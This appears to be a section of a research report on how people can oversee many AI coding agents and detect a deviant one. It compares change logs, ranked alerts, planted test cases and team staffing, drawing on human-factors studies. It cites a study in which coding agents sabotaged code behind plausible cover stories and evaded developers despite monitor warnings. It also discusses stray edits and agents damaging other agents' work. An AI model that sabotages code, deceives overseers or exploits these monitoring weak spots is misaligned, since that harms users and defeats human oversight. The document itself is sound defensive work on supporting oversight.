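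## Which displays help people find the deviant agent?

An overseer of twenty coding agents has to remember what each one did, compare it with what the others did, decide where to look next, and read more than she has time for. Designers have built displays that take over part of each task, but have rarely tested whether these displays help people find one bad agent among many. A display that makes one task easier can also make another harder.

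### Change logs and replay

Most monitoring displays show only the current situation, so someone who looks away has to work out from memory what has changed. Smallman and St. John, in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, describe a *change log*, a table in which software lists each important change it detects, with the time, the aircraft and the kind of change. Selecting a row highlights that aircraft on the map and all of its other changes in the table.

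In the first experiment, students watched 13 or 40 aircraft on a simplified naval display and reported threatening changes. With an ordinary display, they correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. Their confidence fell by 26% after they tried the task, so they had expected to do better. With 40 aircraft, the linked log improved identification speed by 80% and worked about as well as with 13. Another group had an unlinked log and a red circle around every changed aircraft, but the circles gave no improvement over the log alone. All the circles looked the same, so they cluttered the map without showing what had happened.

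A second experiment tested instant replay. In *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes had 35 people watch about 50 aircraft, with about 36 significant changes in each 15-minute session. The screen went blank five times per session, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving. Each person used one of five displays. People with the ordinary display reported about 60% of the changes, and so did people who could replay the interruption at twenty times normal speed. People whose replay also marked the changes reported nearly 80%. People with the linked log reported all of them, and responded 57% faster than people with the ordinary display.

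Simple replay was worse than no aid, because it took time and people still had to spot the changes themselves. After an interruption, people using replay took 32 seconds on average to report a change and reported only half of the changes. They still used it more than thirty times per session, or about six times per interruption, so a company that chose a display by asking its overseers which one they liked could easily end up buying replay.

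Another group saw a small marker on each changed aircraft until they reported the change, but the marker did not describe what had changed. This group missed few changes but made the most errors about what had changed. Markers like these might be enough for an overseer who only needs to know which agent to stop.

The perfect score depended on software that listed every significant change and nothing else. If the software had missed a fifth of the changes, people who watched only the log would have reported 80% of them. People who also watched the map and caught 60% of the missing changes would have reported 92%.

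The log also didn't help people notice changes when they had other work. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, 51 students classified aircraft by threat, decided which to shoot down first and fired missiles, while looking out for aircraft that turned hostile. Those with a change log missed 14.9% of the critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the log, the work felt more demanding and more hostile aircraft hit the participants' ship. People spent only 2.4% of the time looking at the log.

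Unlike the earlier log, this one made no sound when it added an entry, and it listed every change, including the 25 of 33 in each session that were harmless. Those differences can't fully explain the result, because the same log clearly helped when detecting changes was the only task. In that experiment, the 19 students with the log missed fewer changes than the 20 without it and found the task less demanding. They also spent nearly five times as large a share of their time looking at the log as students who had other work. A change log therefore probably suits a full-time overseer better than a programmer who watches agents while writing her own code.

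### A running record for each agent

An overseer reading a log of separate events still has to add them up. A tally with one line per agent would help her find the coding agent that makes nine stray edits in a day, and she could read all twenty numbers in a few seconds. If normal agents average 1.5 stray edits a day and each edit is independent of the others, the deviant agent would have more stray edits than any other agent about 93% of the time after one day, and over 99% after two.

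The calculation assumes that software can recognize a stray edit. That is easy when each agent has its own folder, but much harder when the deviation is a matter of judgment, such as choosing a weak test. For those cases, the overseer could record her suspicions beside each agent's name, so that she at least doesn't have to remember them. The display should also show how much work each agent has done, since an agent that makes ten times as many edits will probably make more stray ones.

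The nearest evidence comes from the ship game, where highlighting the most suspicious ship helped people but adding a tally for that ship made no significant difference. Participants never saw tallies for all the ships, and with history trails they had to do the counting, so the experiments don't show whether tallies for all the ships would help people find the suspect on their own.

### Showing agents side by side

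Memory matters less if the overseer can compare agents doing the same job at the same time. Suppose ten agents are each updating a different web page in the same way. If a display lists in matching columns the files each agent opened and the commands it ran, an agent that opens the password file will look out of place, even to someone who doesn't know exactly what the job requires.

In a study by Porat and colleagues, drone operators noticed faults much sooner when they could see every drone's readings together. But the researchers added coloured flags at the same time, so the study can't show how much the layout helped. The flags compared each reading with the correct value for that drone's stage of flight, so operators only had to look for a flag and didn't have to compare drones.

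The screen could also hold only ten forms, so to fit more, the team grouped twelve readings into four symbols per drone, and later replaced those with a single icon on the map. Operators noticed faults just as quickly with the icon, but they had to click to see which reading was wrong. Finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average until the team added graphs of each reading over time, which cut it to under five minutes in 95% of cases.

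Side-by-side displays hide any fault that most agents share, as in the attack on Hugging Face. They also make an agent with an unusual but legitimate job look guilty. Comparing each agent with its own past behavior avoids both problems, but it misses an agent that has misbehaved from the start.

A swarm display can similarly show every drone or only the group's centre, direction and speed. If one of twenty drones slows by 20%, the group's average speed falls by 1%, so a group display hides almost all of the fault. Showing every drone doesn't necessarily help, because when drones copy their neighbours, their shared drift can hide the failed drone's own motion.

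A display could subtract the group's average movement from each drone's. In the simplified six-drone example from earlier, the failed drone would then appear to move five times as fast as any of the others, in the opposite direction. But this display would hide the shared drift, which the overseer relies on to notice that something is wrong, so she would need the ordinary map as well. None of the swarm experiments described earlier tested a display like this.

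### Alerts, grades and ranked lists

An alert tells the overseer where to look, but she may stop responding if too many alerts are false. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*. For a system in which she looks only where an alert sends her:

overall hit rate = share of deviations flagged × share of alerts opened × share recognized

A more sensitive detector can make oversight worse if it produces so many false alerts that the overseer stops opening them all. Suppose the software flags 80% of deviations, and the overseer opens every alert and recognizes 90% of the real ones. She catches 72% of deviations. Now suppose the software is made more sensitive, so that it flags 95% of deviations but also produces many more false alerts. If she opens only half of the alerts and still recognizes 90% of the real ones she opens, she catches about 43% of deviations.

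Ignoring alerts can be a sensible choice. If one alert in 26 is real and each takes five minutes to check, an overseer spends over two hours on checks for each real deviation. People can also easily blame the cry-wolf effect for other problems. *Supporting dynamic change detection* describes it as unlikely that the harmless entries had taught people to distrust the log, because they used it about as much at the end as at the beginning. They had probably been too busy to use it more from the start.

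False alerts about one agent might also make an overseer respond less to alerts about the others, if she trusts or distrusts the agents as a group. Showing her how often past alerts about each agent were right could limit this, but in Walliser and colleagues' experiment with four drones, a performance display didn't stop people's distrust of one drone from spreading to the others.

*Graded alerts* show overseers roughly how strong the evidence is, which a yes-or-no alert does not, so they can check the strongest cases first. Suppose software scores twenty agents, one of them deviant, and the deviant agent's score averages two standard deviations above the normal average (a d′ of 2). If the software flags every agent that scores at least one standard deviation above the normal average, it will flag the deviant agent 84% of the time and an average of about three normal agents, so about 22%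 of its alerts will be real. If it instead labels scores more than 2.5 standard deviations above the normal average "alarms" and the other flagged scores "warnings", about 72% of alarms and 16% of warnings will be real.

She may open only the alarms, which cover just 31% of deviant agents in this example, and so miss most of what the software found. Porat and colleagues used grades of this kind, with a warning for a reading 5% outside its proper value and a separate mark for a fault. They didn't test a version with only one kind of flag, so we don't know whether the extra level helped.

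A *ranked list* keeps still more of the information by putting all the agents in order of suspicion. With the suspicion scores used earlier and 50 observations of each of the twenty agents, the deviant agent would be first on the list 60% of the time and in the top three 83% of the time. A yes-or-no alert strict enough to keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% would flag it only 25% of the time. The list does better because the overseer checks three agents every shift. If only one shift in ten has a deviant agent, she would make thirty checks over ten shifts and find fewer than one deviant agent on average, so a busy overseer might well stop checking.

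*Supporting dynamic change detection* suggests putting the most important changes at the top of a log, but warns that automatic ranking would make mistakes and that people might rely on it too much. The main worry is deviations that the software misses. People in the ship game usually accepted wrong highlights, and most participants in Foroughi and colleagues' experiment missed the target that the software failed to flag.

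Suppose an overseer working alone would catch half of all deviations. Software flags 60% of all deviations, and she recognizes 90% of those flagged. She catches 74% in total if she keeps watching the unflagged agents as well as before, but only 54% if she stops watching them, which is barely more than without the software. One remedy would be to include a randomly chosen unflagged agent in the list she reviews, without telling her which it is, so that she would sometimes see deviations the software had missed.

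### What ParallelPilot did and didn't test

ParallelPilot, a tool that Long and colleagues built for developers who run several coding agents, combines several of these ideas. It plans which agent should do which task, logs each agent's work and shows a card for each agent with the files it has touched and a one-line summary of what it is doing. A language model reads the logs and makes a card blink when the agent has been inactive for a long time, hits an error or asks a question. When an agent says it has finished, the model notifies the developer and asks them to check the result.

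Each of the 16 developers had 20 minutes to complete six small tasks with ParallelPilot and another 20 minutes to complete six tasks in a different project with ordinary tools. Half used ParallelPilot first. Most of the 16 were fairly new to running agents in parallel.

| Measure | Ordinary tools | ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 | 14 |
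| Tasks completed per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed help" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knew what each agent was working on (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Interventions redirected the agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Tasks completed per minute rose by 63%. The last two ratings didn't change significantly, and the rating for knowing what each agent was working on fell just short of significance after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. Developers also got help with planning, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the display.

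Long and colleagues measured work done and self-reported awareness. They didn't test whether anyone could detect misbehaviour, and none of the tool's four cues covers it. An agent that edits the wrong folder and keeps working would appear as "running", like any other busy agent. Its card might list the stray file, but the developer would have to notice it and remember whose file it was. A fifth cue for files outside an agent's assignment would be simple to add.

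*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes *perceived oversight* (how well people think they checked), *behavioural oversight* (what they did to check) and *effective oversight* (whether they found and dealt with the defect). ParallelPilot's awareness ratings measure perceived oversight. They may be accurate about which agents had stopped, but they are weak evidence of whether a developer would catch one that was doing harm.

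### AI that chooses what a person reads

Rearranging the cards in a display doesn't shorten the underlying logs. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers of agent teams, who had trouble reviewing long conversations between agents to find where an error began. AI can summarize these conversations or pick out the parts that matter, but whether this improves a person's judgment seems to depend on what the AI shows them.

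Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summaries of a web-browsing agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary called Specification. A flowchart can make a process look reasonable while hiding a mistake in one of its steps. The team's redesigned display listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. It made people faster by 0.65 standard deviations but more accurate by only 0.18, though both figures are rough because there were only twelve participants.

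The clearest gain in accuracy comes from legal work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether court cases met the requirements for a ruling against someone who hadn't responded. An AI assistant with citations raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points across 204 paired comparisons. The published relative gain of 6% implies a rise from about 88% to 94%, which would remove nearly half of the errors. Review took 24% to 34% less time. A larger share of what people flagged was correct, and there was no evidence that they found fewer of the true cases.

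Those reviewers could check the assistant's claims against the case file. An overseer gets the same protection only if a summary points to records the agent didn't write, such as the computer's list of changed files. The reviewers also knew which case to examine, whereas an overseer of twenty agents first has to find the one to examine.

People don't always check what an AI helper tells them. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 auditors tried to provoke failures in generative AI, with and without AI helpers. The helpers raised the auditors' average attack success rate from 4.0% to 14.2%. But auditors often accepted the AI detector's assessments and draft reports with few changes. This could be reasonable if the assessments were good, but it means the auditors often added little judgment of their own.

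Long and colleagues cite a 2026 study of sabotage by coding agents, in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect the sabotage. Even when an AI monitor gave an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code, and some said they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. If the 94% describes developers without warnings, the monitor raised the share who stopped the sabotage from about 6% to 44%. The study attributed 67% of the failures to minimal review of the code and 22% to plausible cover stories.

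Showing an overseer the right evidence is only part of the job. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, in which the choice of method affected how often people were exposed to problematic actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. An employer who installs an AI monitor should separately measure how many deviations it flags and what overseers do with the flags.

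| Design | Limit it relieves | Best evidence | Tested with one deviant among many? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked change log | Memory | St. John and colleagues found 100% detection, against about 60% without it; no gain for people with other duties | No, many aircraft changed |
| Instant replay | Memory | Detection stayed near 60%, and responses were slower | No |
| Tally for every agent | Memory | Calculation only | No; the ship game showed a tally only for the leading suspect |
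| Side-by-side forms with status flags | Comparison | Porat and colleagues' operators noticed faults in about 5 seconds | Partly; faults arose among 5 to 20 drones, but without published hit rates |
| Swarm map without the shared drift | Comparison | Calculation only | No |
| Highlighted suspect | Attention | Accuracy rose from about 50% to 75% in the ship game | Yes, one hostile ship among six |
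| Ranked list of all agents | Attention | Calculation only | No |
| ParallelPilot | Attention and reading load | Long and colleagues found 63% more tasks per minute and higher self-rated awareness | No, it didn't test for misbehaviour |
| Summary of requirements and assumptions | Reading load | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found faster checks but no meaningful gain in accuracy | No, one agent at a time |
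| AI assistant with citations | Reading load | Accuracy rose from about 88% to 94% on legal files | No |
| AI monitor that warns of sabotage | Attention and reading load | 56% of developers accepted malicious code despite a warning | No; it tested whether developers caught sabotage in code |

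## Which training and staffing arrangements help?

A display can bring the right log to an overseer's attention, but she still has to judge it. After weeks of clean logs, she will want strong evidence before she reports an agent. Training might make her more willing to report, or better at telling misbehaviour from ordinary work. Her employer could also give her more breaks, fewer agents to watch or a colleague. In the experiments on feedback and planted test cases described below, people saw one picture at a time, such as an X-ray of a bag. The comparisons of one operator with a team used several drones or ground robots, which is closer to the overseer's job, but each had only a handful of participants.

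### Telling people how they did

When targets are rare, telling people after every case whether they were right can make them miss more. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons of searches at low and medium prevalence. Rarity made people more reluctant to report a target, shifting their criterion by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but had no reliable effect on their sensitivity. The shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments with feedback after every case than in experiments with no feedback. That difference is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86), and the experiments may have differed in other ways.

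This is probably because nearly all the feedback confirms there was nothing to find. If one log in 1,000 contains a deviation, an overseer who gets feedback on every log hears "correct, this one was clean" hundreds of times before she hears about a miss. A weekly score might avoid this, but the six results on delayed summaries in Caruso and colleagues' analysis all come from a single publication and show no clear effect.

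Some researchers have deliberately given people feedback that exaggerates their misses. Caruso and colleagues describe one experiment in which researchers relabelled some correct "nothing there" answers as misses, and people then reported more readily and found more targets. In a simulated mammography task, summaries that exaggerated people's misses made them too ready to report. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* also found a benefit from false feedback. Overseers would probably stop trusting an employer who tried this as soon as they found out.

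Reminding people what they haven't checked seems to help little. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments that used eye tracking to show people, as they searched, which parts of the picture they had not yet looked at. Participants didn't search more thoroughly, and they missed rare targets as often as before.

Changing the question people were asked worked better. When they had to pick the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present, the effect of rarity disappeared. It came back when they then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. An overseer could name the most suspicious of her twenty agents at the end of every shift, even if she thinks none has misbehaved. Someone would then have to check an innocent agent after most shifts, so this makes sense only if the check takes little effort.

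### Planting test cases

Many airports test their baggage screeners with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports the item, the software reveals that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take more training. A company could do the same for overseers of coding agents by adding fake stray edits to some of the logs they review.

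Adding logs with planted deviations makes deviations less rare, so the overseer has more reason to expect one. It also lets the employer measure what share of the planted deviations the overseer catches, because the employer knows where they are. If one real log in 1,000 contains a deviation, adding 110 logs with planted deviations for every 1,000 real logs raises the share of logs with deviations to one in ten and gives the overseer 11% more to read.

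*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts a 2007 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe's group that tested short bursts of frequent targets. People searched 1,000 X-rayed bags without feedback, 2% of which contained a target. Interspersed were ten bursts of 40 bags with feedback, which made up 29% of all the bags searched. Half of the bags in the bursts contained a target. With the bursts, people missed no larger a share of the rare targets than of the frequent ones. They also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell bags with targets from bags without them (d′) stayed about the same, so the bursts had only made them more willing to report a target.

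Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) studied professional screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners searched five sets of bags, with threats rare in all but the fourth. They did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that their sensitivity and their readiness to report a threat both rose, and that a similar study of specialists who screen cells for cervical cancer had the same result.

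It is less clear how long the gain lasts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* estimates that it lasts for a few dozen cases after each burst. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, reports that the effects of prevalence and feedback persist from one block of images to the next. If the gain lasts only a few dozen cases, an overseer who reads a hundred logs a day would lose most of the benefit of a morning burst before the afternoon.

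Scattering the planted cases through the day avoids this problem. In the first experiment of *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either all together in the middle or scattered throughout. Both methods raised the hit rate by a similar amount, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

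In a later eye-tracking experiment with two targets, scattered planted targets raised 32 students' hit rate on the real ones from 68% to 76%. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for most of the improvement. False alarms did not rise measurably, which the researchers take as a sign of better sensitivity. But false alarms were so rare that a shift in criterion would be hard to see. If people started with a false-alarm rate of 1%, becoming readier to report could explain the whole gain in hits while adding only about one false alarm per person.

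Planted targets helped even when people got no feedback and weren't told which displays were tests. In the fourth experiment, people who got feedback on the planted cases had a higher overall hit rate than those who didn't (75% against 68%). Their advantage was not reliably larger in the block with planted cases than in the block without them, so it may have been a chance difference between the groups. The researchers still recommend feedback, because people who miss a planted target can't adjust their expectations unless someone points it out.

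### When planted cases fail

Planted cases teach people to look for the kind of case that was planted. In the second experiment with letters, students looked for both a T and an O. When every planted target was the same letter, they found that letter more often and the other letter no more often than before. The 2007 experiments had a similar result with bags. Tools that appeared often helped people find a rarer tool, but a water bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. An overseer who practises on agents that edit files in the wrong folder may get no better at noticing one that skips a security test.

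Planted cases can also cause many more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared them with the system used in Victoria, Australia, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third settles disagreements. Fourteen volunteers searched simulated images, 4% of which contained a target. Under the two-reader system, both members of a pair saw every image. Under the planted-case system, only one person read each image, and readers used the time saved to search images with planted targets, which raised the share of images containing a target to 44%.

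With blurred discs that resembled tumours, planting tests probably raised the hit rate, but false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. With letters, which were easier to tell from the background, there was weak evidence that d′ improved, but people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that nothing was there, against 13.5 seconds under the two-reader system. Stray edits that could pass for sensible shortcuts are more like the blurred discs than the letters. The volunteers became readier to report even though they knew that many of the images were tests, so an employer doesn't have to deceive anyone to get this effect.

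An employer who measures an overseer's hit rate with planted deviations should also allow for chance. If she catches 40 of 50, her estimated hit rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 67% to 89%. Narrowing this to about five points either way would take about 250 planted deviations. The estimate holds only for deviations of the planted kind. If half of the real deviations are of another kind, and she catches 30% of those, her true hit rate is 55%. The hit rate also doesn't include false alarms, so the employer should mix in logs that it knows to be clean and count how many she reports.

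Planted cases may also be easier to spot than real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners at a European airport caught 88% of the planted threats. The study had 51 screeners check 600 of the images for visual artifacts and unrealistic scenes, since a gun that looks pasted in is a poor test of whether someone would notice a real one. A planted edit could look artificial too if the log lacked the commands that led up to it.

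### Learning what normal looks like

Since nobody can plant every kind of deviation, overseers may also need to know normal work well enough to notice anything that doesn't fit. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, researchers trained novices to recognize 14 categories of harmless objects that passengers may carry, without showing them weapons. Over four experiments with simulated baggage, the novices learned to search effectively this way, with better sensitivity. Overseers of coding agents could similarly study many legitimate edits, including the odd ones that an agent makes for good reasons. This would work less well if the agents' normal work changes every few weeks.

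Overseers who rely on software to flag suspicious agents also need practice at catching what it misses. In Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulator, varying the automation's reliability helped people do this. A training session could do something similar by letting a deviation pass without a flag and then showing the overseer that she missed it. A written warning that the software sometimes fails would not give her practice in checking agents it hasn't flagged. But the automation's reliability varied during the simulator task, so expecting the habit to last through months of correct flags after training is an extrapolation.

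### Fewer agents, more breaks

Overseers with fewer agents can spend more time on each one. In the earlier example, one overseer who split 1,000 observations per shift among twenty agents caught 25% of deviant agents. Two overseers with ten agents each would catch 58%, with the same 5% chance of any false alarm across the whole group. Four overseers with five agents each would catch 92%.

Giving each overseer fewer agents doesn't make deviations less rare in the logs she reads. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010), in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, found that splitting the search in space or time did not counteract the misses caused by rarity. An overseer with ten agents would have more time for each log but would still expect it to be clean. She might also get bored, as a pair of drone operators did in one of the team experiments below.

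Breaks counter fading attention, as they did in Mackworth's clock test, so two overseers could take turns every half-hour. But rotation splits the evidence between them. Suppose the deviant agent's shift provides 148 observations, enough for one attentive person to catch it 80% of the time. If two people each see half of them and never compare notes, each has only about a 41% chance of catching it. A shared tally for every agent would prevent this loss, so a company should set one up before it introduces rotation.

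### Should two overseers split the agents or both watch all of them?

With the same figures, two overseers could each watch all twenty agents and combine what they saw. Every agent would again get 100 observations in total, 50 from each person, so in theory they would do exactly as well as if they had split the group. The general rule for two equally good observers who pool their evidence is:

d′ of the pair = d′ of one × √(2 / (1 + r))

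Here r is the correlation between the two people's errors. The pair's d′ is about 41% higher than one person's if their errors are independent (r = 0), and no higher if they always make the same errors (r = 1).

In practice, two people rarely pool all their evidence. They are more likely to give separate verdicts, so the company needs a rule for acting on them. The table shows results calculated by assuming that their errors are independent and holding the chance of stopping any normal agent at 5% per shift.

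| Arrangement for twenty agents | Deviant agents caught |
|---|---|
| One overseer | 25% |
| Two overseers, ten agents each | 58% |
| Both watch all twenty and pool their evidence | 58% |
| Both watch all twenty, and both must report an agent to stop it | 47% |
| Both watch all twenty, and either can stop an agent | 33% |

Separate verdicts lose information because a strong suspicion counts the same as a slight one. Letting either person stop an agent works worst here, because each person must need much stronger evidence before acting to keep the total number of false alarms down.

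Two people reading the same log are unlikely to make independent errors, because a plausible cover story could fool them both. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, even perfect pooling would catch only about 36%. In the 2007 baggage experiments, when one person missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too, and the pair missed no fewer than its better member. The evidence is mixed, however, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites a later study in which a second reader reduced the effect of rarity.

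For deviations that anyone would recognize, such as deleting a database, the main risk is that nobody is looking, which favors having two overseers both watch every agent over splitting the agents between them. Suppose each overseer pays attention 80% of the time and catches every such deviation that happens while she does. Together they catch 80% if they split the agents, and 96% if both watch every agent and their lapses are independent.

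That advantage depends on both overseers continuing to check carefully, and someone who knows that a colleague is checking the same agents may check less carefully. If each overseer's attention dropped from 80% of the time to 50%, together they would catch 75%, less than the 80% they would catch by splitting the agents. The two arrangements do equally well when each overseer sharing the same agents pays attention about 55% of the time. Scoring each person separately on planted cases would show whether their attention had dropped, and would give each of them a reason not to rely on the other.

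Splitting the agents between overseers makes it harder to notice when one agent damages another's work. If two overseers take ten agents each, 200 of the 380 possible pairs of culprit and victim have one agent in each group, so neither overseer sees both agents. A company could reduce this problem by assigning agents that work on the same part of the software to the same overseer.

### Operators working in teams

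In their third study, Porat and colleagues compared experienced drone operators working alone with teams. The operators watched a building through the drones' cameras, reported every vehicle that entered or left, and followed suspicious ones. Some of the single operators, but none of the teams, had a toolkit that could, for example, make a camera revisit a list of points automatically or make one drone follow another.

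| Measure | Two drones: team of two | Two drones: one person | Two drones: one person with toolkit | Three drones: team of three | Three drones: one person with toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed exits | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed entrances | 3% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed suspicious vehicles | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Same vehicle reported more than once | 15% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
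| Time for the mission to settle | 10 min | 6 min | 2 min | 13 min | 3.5 min |

With two drones, adding a second person barely changed how much was missed, and the team described the mission as so calm that it was boring. With three drones, the team missed significantly less than the single operator, even though only the single operator had the toolkit. However, the team needed three people instead of one, and a quarter of the vehicles appeared in more than one report. The two-drone comparison had six operators and the three-drone comparison had eight, so the exact percentages are not very reliable.

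Duplicate reports would matter to an overseer's employer because two reports about a coding agent can seem like stronger evidence than one even when they describe the same edit. The time a new team takes to settle in also matters when planning rotations. If a team needed ten minutes after every handover, changing teams every half-hour would lose a third of the watch.

Four operators with four drones talked constantly and filed so many duplicate reports that Porat and colleagues could not analyse the results properly. The researchers concluded that teams need rules or tools for coordinating. They judged that one operator works better than a team when the cameras cover overlapping areas, but that a team works better when the areas are unconnected. They recommend two drones per operator, with a third when necessary.

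Their fourth study divided the work by task. A slow ground robot patrolled a border fence, with one camera for steering and another for spotting hazards. About 100 events occurred in an hour, so the job was busier than watching well-behaved agents.

| Arrangement | Missed obstacles | Missed fence hazards | Time to identify an obstacle | Time to identify a fence hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, one robot: one steers, one observes | 3% | 2% | 4 s | 3 s |
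| One person, one robot: steers and observes | 6% | 5% | 7 s | 9 s |
| One person, five robots: only observes | 4% | 3% | 5 s | 4.5 s |

A person who only observed five robots did better than a person who had to both observe and steer one. All the missed obstacles were holes in the ground, which are harder to see than objects lying on it. The same three people worked alone in both arrangements, so practice may have helped them with the five robots.

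These figures suggest that relieving an overseer of other duties could help more than cutting the number of agents she watches. With twenty coding agents and two employees, one could answer the agents' questions and fix their problems while the other only looked for misbehaviour. They would need a quick way to act on what the observer found, such as letting her pause an agent herself. When the robot had separate people for steering and observing, it often stopped late because the observer had to tell the driver about each hazard first.
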